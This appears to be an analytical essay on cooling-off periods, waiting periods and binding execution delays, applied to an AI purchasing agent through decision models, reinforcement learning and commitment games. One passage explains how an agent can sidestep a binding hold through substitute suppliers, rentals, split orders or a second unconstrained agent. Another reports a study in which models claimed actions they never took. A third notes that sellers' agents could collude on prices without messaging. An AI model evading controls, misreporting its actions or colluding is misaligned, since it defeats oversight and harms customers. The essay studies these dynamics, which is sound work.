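### Waiting for a handgun

A handgun waiting period also follows a decision, since the buyer has already started the purchase. But it can work even if the buyer never reconsiders the purchase. Someone who tries to buy a gun in a rage may still collect it five days later and keep it for years without using it. The wait may have prevented a death by keeping the gun out of reach while the buyer was angry.

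*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in US state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. The waits typically lasted two to seven days. The paper compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed elsewhere, and found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent.

States that choose to adopt a wait may differ from the rest in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also studied a wait imposed by federal law. In 1994 the Brady Act introduced a five-day wait that was new to 19 states. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun did not turn to other weapons. Most versions of the analysis also showed a reduction in gun suicides, but that finding did not hold when the analysis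 allowed each state its own underlying trend.

Other estimates are much less favourable, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 17 percent reduction. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that gun homicides under a waiting period are 0.99 times the level expected without one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17 percent reduction would be 0.83, outside that interval. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 0.99 estimate covers the effect from the fifth year after a law takes effect. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* also reports limited evidence of an effect on homicides, and somewhat better evidence of one on suicides.

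Even if waits do save lives, the state data can't show how. A few days give a buyer's anger or despair time to cool, but they also give the police time to check the buyer, which was the purpose of the Brady wait. The check gives new information to the police rather than the buyer, and the police can stop the sale whatever the buyer now wants. Luca and colleagues accounted for background checks separately, but the effects of a wait and a check are hard to separate when one law introduces both.

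### Waiting with the choice in view

Experiments can separate these explanations better. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of digits. Workers chose how many tables to do in each of two one-hour periods. A worker who did everything in the first period had 40 tables to count, while one who put everything off had up to 60, depending on the terms offered. The experimenters varied when workers saw these terms, when they chose and when the work began.

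| Workers saw the terms | They chose | The work began | Average tables in first work period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | At once | At once | 30.4 |
| At the start | After an hour | Right after the choice | 35.4 |
| At the start | At once | An hour after the choice | 31.6 |
| After an hour | At once | Right after the choice | 29.1 |

Workers who had an hour to consider the terms did about 17 percent more of the tables early than those who chose at once, and so had less work in total. Those who waited an hour without knowing the terms did no better than those who had not waited. Even for people, then, waiting made no measurable difference unless they knew what they would be choosing.

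The third row shows a binding delay, in which workers fixed the division an hour before the work began and could not change it. If present bias had caused the procrastination, this should have helped as much as waiting to choose, because all the work was still in the future when they decided. It produced only about a quarter of the improvement that waiting did. Imas and colleagues think that people find later effort hard to imagine and that an hour's thought helps them imagine it. If so, a binding delay helps less because it holds people to a choice they made before thinking it through.

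The workers were at home, so some may have asked a friend or looked something up. Imas and colleagues therefore repeated the first two conditions with 72 people in a laboratory, without phones or conversation, and found an increase of 14 percent. Immediately after choosing, the participants answered unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. Those who had waited averaged 2.00 out of 3, compared with 1.97 for those who had not waited. The wait seems to have helped only with the choice they had been able to think about, without making them more careful in general.

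A field trial at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, found a similar effect. Researchers gave 258 customers a coupon worth one bag of flour, rising by one bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Among customers who could use the coupon at once, 25 percent took the single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule began. This trial isolates the effect of the delay less well, because customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back whatever they chose.

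In the conditions where waiting helped, participants waited before deciding. No participant chose, waited an hour and then had a chance to revise, as a cooling-off rule allows. Sovern's survey gives some reason to expect a smaller effect when the wait follows the choice, since people may be reluctant to reopen a choice they have already made.

### What a wait can change for a language model

A language model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its input, its settings and usually a random draw. If the weights, input and settings are the same on Wednesday as on Monday, the model is equally likely to cancel on either day, and its answers can differ only by chance.

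So a delay alone does not reduce the sales pressure on the agent. Suppose a supplier's message on Monday urges the agent to order before midnight because stocks are running out. A salesman leaves the house, but this message stays in the agent's input and may be just as persuasive on Wednesday. To get the effect of a cooling-off period, the company has to remove the message. The harness could prompt the model to review the order with a fresh input that contains the price, the specification and the company's needs but not the sales talk. This review would work equally well two seconds or two days after the order.

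A model also does not need a delay to deliberate. The workers in the experiment could think throughout their hour, but a model computes nothing about an order between calls. A company that wants more thought can let the model reason longer before it places the order. This may change the choice without improving it. In the questionnaire by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, reasoning in writing made one small model's choices less orderly and another's more orderly.

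Whether a second look improves the purchase depends on whether it can tell good orders from bad ones. Suppose a review cancels a share *h* of the bad orders and a share *a* of the good ones. The order is then worth

0.6 × 50(1 − *a*) − 0.4 × 60(1 − *h*) = 6 + 24*h* − 30*a*.

A review with no information about the quality of the goods cancels good and bad orders equally often, so *h* = *a* and the order is worth 6 − 6*a*. If the review cancels one order in ten, the value drops from 6 to 5.4. The order was worth placing on Monday's information, so cancelling it on the same information loses money on average.

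The result is different if the agent overlooked something on Monday, such as a complaint in its files from an earlier customer. A more careful review might then catch half of the bad orders and wrongly cancel a tenth of the good ones, which would raise the value to 15. The review raises the value if *h* is more than 1.25 times *a*. A different reviewer may meet that condition more easily than the same model with the same input, which is likely to miss the complaint again. But a second model that makes similar mistakes would add little.

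An actual delay is useful when something outside the model takes time. The test report may not come out until Tuesday, or the manager may read pending orders only once a day. If the report is available immediately and the reviewer is another program, the company can finish the review in seconds and drop the two-day hold.

The surveys of shoppers suggest that, when the report arrives, the harness should also mention the right to cancel in the agent's input and prompt the agent to look at the order again. The agent won't use the right unless both happen. The company must also choose what happens to an order that isn't reviewed. Under the usual consumer rule the order goes through, which is worth 6 on average at the original odds. If orders instead lapse unless the agent confirms them, an unreviewed order is worth 0. The consumer rule is the better default at those odds, but if the goods were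 as likely to be bad as good, an unreviewed order that went through would lose 5 on average, so letting it lapse would be better.

### Putting a price on cancellation

Free cancellation costs sellers little as long as buyers rarely use it. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. If an agent cancelled 40 percent of its orders, its suppliers would probably want to charge for cancellations.

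Suppose the supplier charges a cancellation fee *c*, while the goods still cost 100. After a good report the agent keeps the order and gains 50. After a bad one it can keep the order and lose 60, or cancel and lose *c*. It cancels if *c* is below 60, and the order is then worth

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × *c* = 30 − 0.4*c*.

With a fee of 10 the order is worth 26, and with a fee of 50 it is worth 10. In both cases the agent still cancels after every bad report. The fee takes money from the company without changing what the agent does on Tuesday. Only a fee of 60 or more binds the agent, and the order is then worth 6, as it is when cancellation is impossible. (At exactly 60 the agent is indifferent.)

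If the possible losses vary, a fee can prevent some cancellations but not others. Suppose bad goods bring a loss of either 20 or 100, with equal probability, and the report reveals which. The average loss is still 60. With a fee of 30, the agent keeps the order if the loss would be 20 and cancels if it would be 100, so the order is worth 30 − 0.4 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30) = 20. The fee blocks only the less valuable revision, which might suit a company that worries about its agent dropping orders for trivial reasons.

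When the news is less reliable, a smaller fee is enough to stop the agent from cancelling. If the report is right four times in five, the goods may still be good after a bad report, so keeping the order loses 30 on average instead of 60. The agent then cancels only if the fee is below 30. With a fee of 40, it would keep every order if reports were this unreliable, but would cancel the bad ones if reports were fully reliable.

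The fee also affects which orders the agent places. If the goods are good with probability *p*, an order with a fee *c* below 60 is worth placing when 50*p* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* exceeds c/(50 + *c*). With a fee of 10, this threshold is one in six. With no fee it is zero, so the agent could gain by ordering goods that are almost certainly bad and cancelling nearly all of them. The supplier would bear the cost of setting those goods aside. The EU exception for market prices prevents a similar use of the consumer's right to cancel.

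The effort of cancelling can deter a buyer just as a fee does, and people and agents differ most in how much that effort affects them. Finding the notice, writing to the seller and sending back the goods may be enough trouble to make a person keep a bad purchase. An agent can send the same message with one tool call, so a procedure that deters most shoppers may hardly slow it down. A fee limits the agent only if the agent takes it into account. If the agent ignores a fee of 80 and cancels after every bad report, the order is worth 30 − 0.4 × 80 = −2, and the company would have been better off with an order that nobody could cancel.

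A cancellable delay therefore gives whoever may cancel an option in the financial sense, a right they may use but need not. In the example the company's agent holds the option, which adds 24 to the value of the order if cancelling is free. If only the supplier may cancel, and it reads the same report, it will cancel when the goods are worth 150, because it can sell them to someone else at that price, and deliver them when they are worth 40. The company then gets only the goods worth 40, so the order is worth −0.4 × 60 = −24 to the company. If both sides may cancel for free, one of them always does, and the order is worth nothing.

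## What a binding delay still leaves the agent free to do

If neither the company nor its supplier may cancel, the order goes through on Wednesday whatever Tuesday's report contains, and it is worth 6 at the original odds. But the agent could have worded the order differently on Monday, and on Tuesday it can still place another order, arrange to return the goods, or buy from someone else. A binding delay fixes one action, so how much it constrains the agent depends on what the agent can still achieve through other actions.

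Engineers have worked on a version of this problem for decades, because machines often respond late. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, mention hydraulic car brakes, which usually take more than 0.4 seconds to produce the desired deceleration. A car moving at 30 metres per second covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds, and nothing the driver decides in that time makes the brakes respond sooner.

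### A queue that nobody can change

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward r(*s*, *a*). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ below 1 makes rewards count for less the later they come.

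In the standard model, an action runs as soon as the agent chooses it. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, study an execution delay of *m* steps, where the action chosen at time *t* runs at time *t* + *m*, so *m* actions are always pending in a queue. Suppose each step is a day and *m* = 2. On Tuesday the agent observes the state, and the action it chose on Sunday runs. Monday's action moves to the front of the queue, and Tuesday's joins behind it to run on Thursday.

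The present state no longer tells the agent all it needs to know, because the pending actions also affect what happens next. The remedy is to count the queue as part of the state. Write the extended state as *x* = (*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ), where *a*₁ is the action about to run. If the agent now chooses *a*, the next extended state is

(*s*′, *a*₂, …, *a*ₘ, *a*), where *s*′ has probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁),

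and the reward for this step is r(*s*, *a*₁). The new choice *a* affects neither *s*′ nor the reward. It only joins the end of the queue. This is a binding delay in mathematical form, since every pending action moves up one place per step and the agent can't remove or change any of them.

The extended states form the set *X* = *S* × *A*^*m*, on which the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process without delay. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy produces the same pattern of states and rewards in both descriptions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the same construction for agents that observe the state late, and notes that the best policy for the extended problem is also best for the delayed one. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent needs only the last observed state and the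 actions chosen since, because these make anything older redundant.

Acting late and seeing late are the same mathematical problem, a result that Liotet credits to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). A two-day binding hold on everything the purchasing agent does is therefore like giving it all its news two days late. The equivalence breaks down if even one useful action escapes the hold, because the agent can then use that action to respond to today's news, which an agent whose news arrives late cannot do.

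The extended problem represents the delayed one exactly, but it can be very large. With 10 possible actions and a delay of 10 steps, each state of the world has ten billion possible queues. Derman and colleagues show that policy iteration, a standard method of finding the best policy, can need a number of rounds proportional to |*S*||*A*|^*m*, although their proof relies on a general result about problems of that size and doesn't use the special structure of a queue. In their maze experiments, a learner that stored a value for every extended state ran out of memory at long delays.

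Derman and colleagues propose using non-stationary Markov policies to avoid extending the state to include the queue of pending actions. Such a policy ignores the queue and looks only at the present state and the time, so it may choose different actions in the same state at different times. They state that the agent loses nothing by restricting itself to these policies. This is easy to see if chance plays no part, because the agent can work out from the starting state and the time which actions it must have put in the queue.

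If chance does play a part, the claim seems too strong. Imagine an agent that restocks a shop and sometimes reorders after a day of unusually high sales. If it sees only today's stock and the date, it can't tell whether it reordered yesterday, and it may order twice. The algorithm that Derman and colleagues go on to build does use the queue of pending actions. It predicts the state in which a new action will run, then chooses an action to suit that state. It saves memory by storing values for states rather than for every combination of state and queue. In the maze, the training it needed grew in proportion to the delay, while the training for the learner with extended states grew exponentially.

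### Old information, new actions

A small example, adapted from Derman and colleagues, shows how the queue reduces the agent's reward. The world has two possible states and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if the action that runs matches the state at that moment, and nothing otherwise.

Without a delay, the agent matches every time. With a delay of *m* steps, it does best to choose the action that suits the present state and hope that the state will be the same when the action runs. Write *q*ₘ for the probability that it will be. The state after one more step equals today's if it was already equal and stayed, or if it was different and switched back, so

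*q*ₘ₊₁ = 0.9*q*ₘ + 0.1(1 − *q*ₘ) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*ₘ.

Since *q*₀ = 1, and each step shrinks the distance from one half by a factor of 0.8, the best match rate is

*q*ₘ = 1/2 + 1/2 (0.8)^*m*.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

At a delay of 10 the agent does little better than chance, but it still responds to what it sees. Suppose the delay is 5 and the state switches at step 20. The actions already queued for steps 20 to 24 are wrong. At step 20 the agent sees the switch and chooses the other action, which runs at step 25 and is right unless the state has switched again by then. The agent's actions continue to track the state, five steps late.

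An agent that had to commit to 100 actions at the outset would do much worse, with an average match rate of 0.525. Almost all of its small advantage over a coin toss would come from the first few steps. The agent with the five-step delay cannot change its chosen actions either, but it keeps choosing new ones, so its match rate is 0.66 at every step once the initial queue has run.

The loss also depends on how quickly information goes out of date. If the state persists with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.98, and the match rate at a delay of 10 is still 0.91. Liotet points out that a delayed agent loses nothing in a deterministic environment, because it can calculate exactly which state its action will meet. It would learn nothing useful during the wait, so it would have no reason to revise the action even if it could.

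Liotet also shows that a longer delay narrows the range of results that different policies can achieve. In the example, an agent that wanted to mismatch could do so every time with no delay, but only 66 percent of the time with a delay of 5. The delay therefore reduces a hostile agent's ability to use fresh information as much as it reduces a helpful agent's. A company that distrusts its agent might accept the lower match rate for this reason.

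### Allowing for the wait

In the original version of the example, the state is likely to switch at each step. Suppose the probability of a switch is 0.9 and two agents face the same binding delay of one step. The first ignores the delay and chooses the action that suits the present state, so its action matches the state at execution 10 percent of the time. The second expects the switch and chooses the other action, which matches 90 percent of the time.

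Derman and colleagues tested how much such foresight helps in a maze, two physical control tasks and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. They compared their predicting algorithm with an ordinary learner that ignored the delay and with one that received the whole queue as part of its input. The predicting algorithm performed best in 39 of 42 experiments. In the maze, the learner that ignored the delay failed in every delayed run. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, a delay of 5 steps ruined that learner's performance, while the predicting algorithm still did well at 25.

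The Atari results probably overstate how well the method would work for a purchasing agent, since the method used the game simulator to predict future states and a purchasing agent has no simulator of its suppliers. On the pole task, where the algorithm had to learn its own model, Derman and colleagues found that a better model could improve the reward by 20 to 30 percent.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm plans in a similar way. It runs the pending actions through a learned model to estimate where they will lead, then compares possible sequences of new actions from that point on. The agent can't change its pending actions, but if one of them now looks like a mistake, it can already choose the action that will correct it. That correction will also be *m* steps late.

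### An order that says when not to run

So far, every pending action has been a fixed act such as "buy". Suppose the payment system also accepts conditional orders. On Monday the agent submits "buy on Wednesday only if Tuesday's report is good", and nobody can then withdraw or change it. This order is worth 30, the same as an order the agent can cancel for free. If the report is right only four times in five, both orders are worth 19.2. A conditional plan like this already contains the choices a consistent agent would make on Tuesday, so the agent gains nothing by making them later. In the matching example, an agent that could queue "do whatever suits the state at the time" would match every time, however long the delay.

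The two orders are equally good only if the agent has thought of everything that could matter. Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that the customer for the goods drops out on Tuesday, which would make them worth 40 whatever their quality. An agent that can cancel does so when it hears the news, and its order is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. An agent that did not foresee this and made its order depend only on the report will still buy after a good one, so its order is worth

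0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 60 = 23.4.

An unconditional binding order would be worth −0.6. In this case, the conditional order provides most of the value of the right to cancel, and the remaining 3.6 is the right's value as protection against surprises.

The company must also decide what a condition may refer to. If the agent can write "buy unless I send a message by Tuesday night", it can in effect cancel the order. Something other than the agent must also establish whether the condition is met, as with the present-biased agent's plan to wait. A forged report could still prevent a good purchase or trigger a bad one, but it could not make the order do anything the agent had not written into it on Monday.

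### Undoing the order after it has run

Now suppose the order is unconditional and binding, but the supplier takes goods back for 85. After a bad report the agent can't stop the delivery, but it can return the goods and lose 15 instead of 60. The order is then worth

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 15 = 24.

The binding rule reduced the order's value from 30 to 6, and the option to return the goods recovers 18 of the lost 24. For the agent, returning the goods is the same as cancelling for a fee of 15. If the supplier paid 40 or less for returned goods, the agent would be bound just as it is by a cancellation fee of 60 or more.

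An offsetting action can be better than a cancellation, because the agent takes it later and may know more by then. With a report that is right four times in five, a cancellable order is worth only 19.2. If the agent can inspect the delivered goods before deciding whether to return them, it doesn't need the report, and the binding order is still worth 24. The EU right of withdrawal gives consumers a similar advantage, because the withdrawal period for goods runs from delivery.

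The company could make offsetting more expensive by putting returns through the same two-day queue. Suppose the supplier refunds 85 on the day of delivery and 10 less for each day after that. If the agent requests a return on Tuesday, it takes effect on Thursday and brings in 75, so the order is worth 20. A longer queue would reduce the refund further.

Some actions cannot be offset afterwards. If the agent had instead decided to email a confidential design to a competitor, no later message could undo the disclosure. The only way to prevent the harm would be to cancel the email before it was sent, which a binding delay would rule out. A company would therefore most want someone to be able to cancel actions of this kind.

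### Avoiding the delay altogether

The agent knows about the hold before it decides, so the hold can change what it does on Monday. It might turn down some orders that it would have placed if it could cancel them, order smaller quantities, or favour suppliers that accept returns, all of which the rule allows.

The agent may also switch to an action that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the hold applies only to the company's regular supplier, and another supplier sells the same goods for 115 with immediate delivery. The agent can wait for Tuesday's report and buy there only if it is good, which is worth

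0.6 × (150 − 115) = 21.

This is much better than the 6 the agent expects from a binding order, so it never places one. It keeps using the latest news, and the company pays 15 extra for each purchase. If the other supplier charges an extra *k*, the agent expects to gain more by avoiding the hold whenever 0.6(50 − *k*) is above 6, that is, whenever *k* is below 40. The agent can end up doing this just by comparing expected gains, without intending to evade the rule.

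A company may overlook a substitute for the delayed action because it looks like a different kind of action. If the delay applies to purchases but not rentals, the agent might rent the goods instead. If it applies only to orders above a certain amount, the agent might place several smaller ones. The agent might also ask a second agent that isn't subject to the delay to buy the goods.

### Four conditions for a delay to bind

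The delay stops the agent from acting on Tuesday's news about this order only if four conditions all hold. The order must be unconditional. Nobody acting on the agent's wishes may cancel or alter it. Offsetting it must cost at least as much as leaving it alone. The delay must also cover substitutes, meaning other actions that would serve the same purpose. The table shows what happens in the purchase example when only one condition fails.

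| Condition that fails | What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes delivery whatever the report | 6 |
| Unconditional content | Lets the report decide whether the order runs | 30 |
| No cancellation | Cancels after a bad report | 30 |
| Costly offsetting | Returns bad goods for 85 | 24 |
| Coverage of substitutes | Waits, then buys elsewhere for 115 if the report is good | 21 |

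The condition against cancellation can fail even if nobody has granted a right to cancel. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) studies delays of random length in a system that always runs the newest decision available. In one example, the agent's decision at step 0 has a delay of 5 and its decision at step 1 has a delay of 4, so both are ready at step 5. The system runs the newer one, and the older one never runs. The agent doesn't choose the delays in this model, but an agent that could choose between fast and slow actions could use a fast one to displace a slow one it no longer wanted, unless the queue ran every action it had accepted.

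An agent can perform much better under delay if it can replace its pending actions. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, tested several kinds of queue with a controller that moves simulated bodies by planning a short sequence of actions ahead. They delayed, dropped and reordered the controller's messages to the body. When the body had to carry out a fixed block of actions from each plan, much as some robots do, the controller kept only 27 percent of its normal score on average. When newer plans could replace the remaining steps of older ones, it kept 72 percent.

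The controller had not been trained to allow for delays, so the 27 percent probably overstates the loss a binding queue would cause for an agent that had been. Wen and colleagues also tested two methods that do allow for delays. One, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, lost about a third of the score it achieved when messages arrived normally, and the other lost nothing. But both scored far below the main controller when messages arrived normally, so the comparison shows only that preparation can make an agent less sensitive to delay.

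In the matching example, a right to withdraw pending actions without replacing them would be useless, because a withdrawn action earns nothing, as does a mismatched one. The agent would need the right to alter them, which would restore its match rate to 1.00 at any delay. In the purchase example, withdrawal is enough because it avoids a loss of 60. A rule against cancellation should therefore cover both withdrawal and alteration, because the agent would use one or the other depending on the action.

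When more than one condition fails, repairing one may achieve little. Suppose the agent can return bad goods for 85 and can also buy from the other supplier for 115. Its best course is to place the binding order and return the goods if they are bad, which is worth 24. If the company persuades the regular supplier to refuse returns, the agent waits for the report and uses the other supplier, which is worth 21. Ending returns therefore reduces the value of the agent's freedom to revise by only 3. To reduce that value to 6, the company would also have to stop the agent from using the other supplier.

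## When other parties respond: revision before a deadline and credible commitment

If suppliers and rivals watch the queue, an agent's right to cancel can work against it. A supplier that produces only for firm orders won't start on one the agent can still cancel on Tuesday. Strotz's planners bound themselves against their own later preferences, but this agent would still want the goods on Tuesday and binds itself to get the supplier to start.

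Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of conflict in 1960. In his example, which Caruana and Einav (2008) retell in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, an army burns the bridges behind it. The enemy now knows the army can't retreat and an attack would bring heavy losses, so it doesn't attack. But if the enemy can commit itself to attacking before the army burns the bridges, the enemy wins easily.

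### One game, solved twice

Suppose the company also sells goods in a market with one rival. On Monday its agent files a production order that will run on Wednesday. The rival sees the filing and fixes its own output on Tuesday. The payoffs below, with the company's listed first, come from an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998).

| | Rival's output is low | Rival's output is moderate |
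|---|---|---|
| Company's output is high | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Company's output is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

In the first case, the agent may revise its order until it runs. Moderate output pays the company more than high output whatever the rival does (6.40 against 4.80, or 3.20 against 1.60). So if the agent files for high output on Monday, the rival expects it to cut the order later and chooses moderate output. The agent does cut the order, and the company receives 3.20 and the rival 4.80. The filing has no effect, because the outcome would have been the same if neither firm had seen the other's plans.

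If the order is binding, the rival's best reply to high output is low output, which earns it 2.40 instead of 0.80, and its best reply to moderate output is moderate output. The agent can therefore earn the company 4.80 with high output or 3.20 with moderate output, so it files for high output. The company earns 1.60 more than it would if the agent could revise the order, and the rival earns 2.40 less.

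The rival gives way to a revisable order only if the agent's right to revise ends before the rival has to decide. If the agent could cancel only until midnight on Monday, the rival would face a fixed order on Tuesday and give way as it does to a binding one. The same would happen if the agent could cancel until Wednesday but the rival could wait until Thursday.

An order that the agent can withdraw may still influence others if the agent has no reason to withdraw it. Two agents that care only about delivering to the same warehouse can settle on one as soon as either files an order. Kamada (2012), in *Essays in Revision Games*, studies players who get chances to revise at separate random times before a deadline. In such games with two players, if one outcome is best for both, it is the only equilibrium, meaning the only result where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

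### The other side has to see the commitment

Schelling required a commitment to be irreversible and reliably communicated. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a small chance of error in communication can undermine a commitment. Suppose the rival's report of the company's order is wrong with a small probability ε. If the rival is certain that the agent files for high output, it will treat a report of moderate output as an error and keep its own output low. But then the agent can file for moderate output and always collect 6.40, so the rival was wrong to be certain. However small ε is, both firms choose moderate output in the only equilibrium where neither randomises.

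Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the advantage disappears only if one rules out randomising. In the production game there is also an equilibrium in which the agent files for high output with probability 1 − ε. The rival believes a report of high output. After a report of moderate output, it still chooses low output with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

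The company expects to earn about 4.78 when the error rate is 1 percent and 4.60 when it is 10 percent. Both are close to the 4.80 it earns when the rival sees the order perfectly.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin, with 20 pairs at each level of noise and a new partner in each of five rounds. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 first movers chose the equivalent of high output in the first round and 19 did so in the last. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise discouraged many first movers initially, but fewer as they gained experience. The 1 percent condition was a mild test, since only one wrong signal occurred in its hundred plays. A later model also departs from Bagwell's result. In Pelosse's (2024) *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the second mover can pay for a more precise view of the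 first mover's action, and there is an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

The rival may find it harder to verify the rule that locks a pending order than to read the order itself. Let *w* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the agent can still revise. After the agent files for high output, the rival expects to earn 1.60(1 − 2*w*) more from low output than from moderate output, so it chooses low output only if *w* is below one half. An agent with a secret right to cancel would do best, because the rival would choose low output and the agent could then cut its order and earn 6.40. A sensible rival will therefore ask to inspect the software that enforces the lock.

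### Commitments that AI agents make to people

A commitment can also help the party that observes it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for a robot that should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. The robot assumes a person plans for the worst action that its earlier commitments still allow. Each commitment rules out some actions, so the person can count on more, and the robot scores higher on its objective. The robot might label its buttons correctly or promise to respond to a spoken command in a fixed way, without guessing what the person wants.

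Heitzig and Potham's measure raises the probability of reaching each possible goal to an exponent above 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. With an exponent of 2, a person who can reach either of two goals for certain has a power of 1 bit. If the person doesn't know what the buttons do and reaches each goal only half the time, the sum is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and the power is −1 bit. They include the pessimistic planner to give the robot this incentive, and don't claim that people plan that way. A robot that remained free to change what its buttons do would give the person much less to rely on.

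Present-day agents sometimes fail at a more basic level, by promising actions they cannot perform. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind the user tomorrow but will not run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to models in five set-ups with different tools. Where the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 percent of responses from four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters either promised something impossible or claimed an action the model had not taken. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 percent, though it also judged its own replies.

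Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of the requests from templates and found almost no such requests in real chat logs, so the 45.9 percent does not estimate how often this happens in daily use. Their results for agents with a scheduler are more relevant to delayed actions. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a later action without calling the tool to schedule it. Telling the smaller models when they would run nearly halved their failures when they had no way to act, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Using a checker to flag bad promises and then rewriting those replies worked better.

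An action already in the queue will run even if the agent is no longer running. A counterparty should therefore look for a queued order and give little weight to the agent's statement that it will place one.

### Revising in view of each other until the deadline

In the production game, the rival responds only once. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies games in which all players can keep responding. Players prepare actions that the others can see, and chances to revise them arrive at random until a known deadline. Only the last actions prepared are carried out, once, at the deadline. This is a cancellable delay in which no player can be sure of another chance to cancel.

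Kamada's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the paper, introduces the idea with two samurai hired to guard a village. Bandits will attack once, with probability *p* each night. Each evening, each samurai either shows up at the gate or hides, and sees what the other does. When the bandits come, the samurai get 2 each if both defend and 0 each if both hide. If only one hides, he gets 3 and the defender gets −1. A samurai who hides tonight gains 1 if the attack comes tonight but loses 2 if it comes later, because the other will have stopped showing up. Ignoring impatience, both keep defending as long as *p* ≤ 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at most two thirds.

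A fixed deadline makes this harder because the time left to retaliate runs out. Suppose two agents each prepare goods for the other. Goods of quality *a* are worth *a* to the recipient and cost the maker *a*²/2. If they chose only once, each would choose quality 0, since quality benefits only the other agent. Both would be better off if they both chose quality 1, because each would then get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0.

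Now suppose that both agents get chances to revise at the same moments, once an hour on average. In the best equilibrium among those that rely on a threat to drop to 0 for good, both agents start at quality 1 and stay there until the last hour. If a chance to revise then arrives with *t* hours left, both set their quality to *t*.

With half an hour left, for example, both agents choose 0.5. An agent that chose 0 instead would save 0.125, but it would keep that saving only if no further chance to revise arrived. The probability of that is about 0.61, so the expected saving is about 0.076. If another chance did arrive, the other agent would drop to 0 as well, and the expected loss from the end of cooperation is also about 0.076. An agent asked to supply more than 0.5 would therefore do better by choosing 0.

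Each agent expects to earn about 0.37, or 74 percent of what it would earn under full cooperation. If their first choices had been binding, both would have chosen 0 and earned nothing. In the production game the company gained by giving up its right to revise, but here both agents benefit because each can revise if the other cheats.

A longer delay would not help them, since they change nothing before the last hour. In Kamada's general result, the expected outcome also doesn't depend on how often chances to revise arrive, if the delay is long enough for players to start at full cooperation. More frequent chances only move the adjustments closer to the deadline.

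This kind of cooperation may harm customers. When Kamada applies the model to two firms that set output, the firms earn almost 97 percent of the profit they could earn by acting as a monopoly. Sellers' agents that could see each other's pending orders and revise their own might therefore keep prices high without exchanging messages.

The result is fragile, though. Never cooperating is also an equilibrium. Kamada also proves that cooperation is impossible if each player has finitely many actions and one of them is best whatever the others do. If the bandits' attack were due at a known hour, neither samurai would defend. Close to that hour, another revision is very unlikely and hiding still gains 1, so both would hide. Knowing this, they would have no reason to defend earlier. Cooperation is possible in the goods example because the agents can reduce quality by ever smaller amounts, which orders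 for whole units don't allow. When each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, cooperation also fails if players cannot react to what happened just before each choice, however short that lag is. Software that checks the queue at intervals might well have such a lag.

### When backing out becomes more expensive

In Caruana and Einav's model, players can change their announced actions as often as they like, but changing costs more as the deadline approaches. Shortly before the deadline, it costs more than any player could gain by it. A player becomes committed to an action once switching would cost more than the player would gain, so players can become committed at different times. In the purchase example, a cancellation fee that rose during Tuesday would commit the agent to bad goods once the fee passed 60.

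One of their examples has a firm already in a market (the incumbent) and a possible entrant. The final decisions take effect at time 20, and changing an announcement at time *t* costs *t*. The incumbent's payoff comes first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

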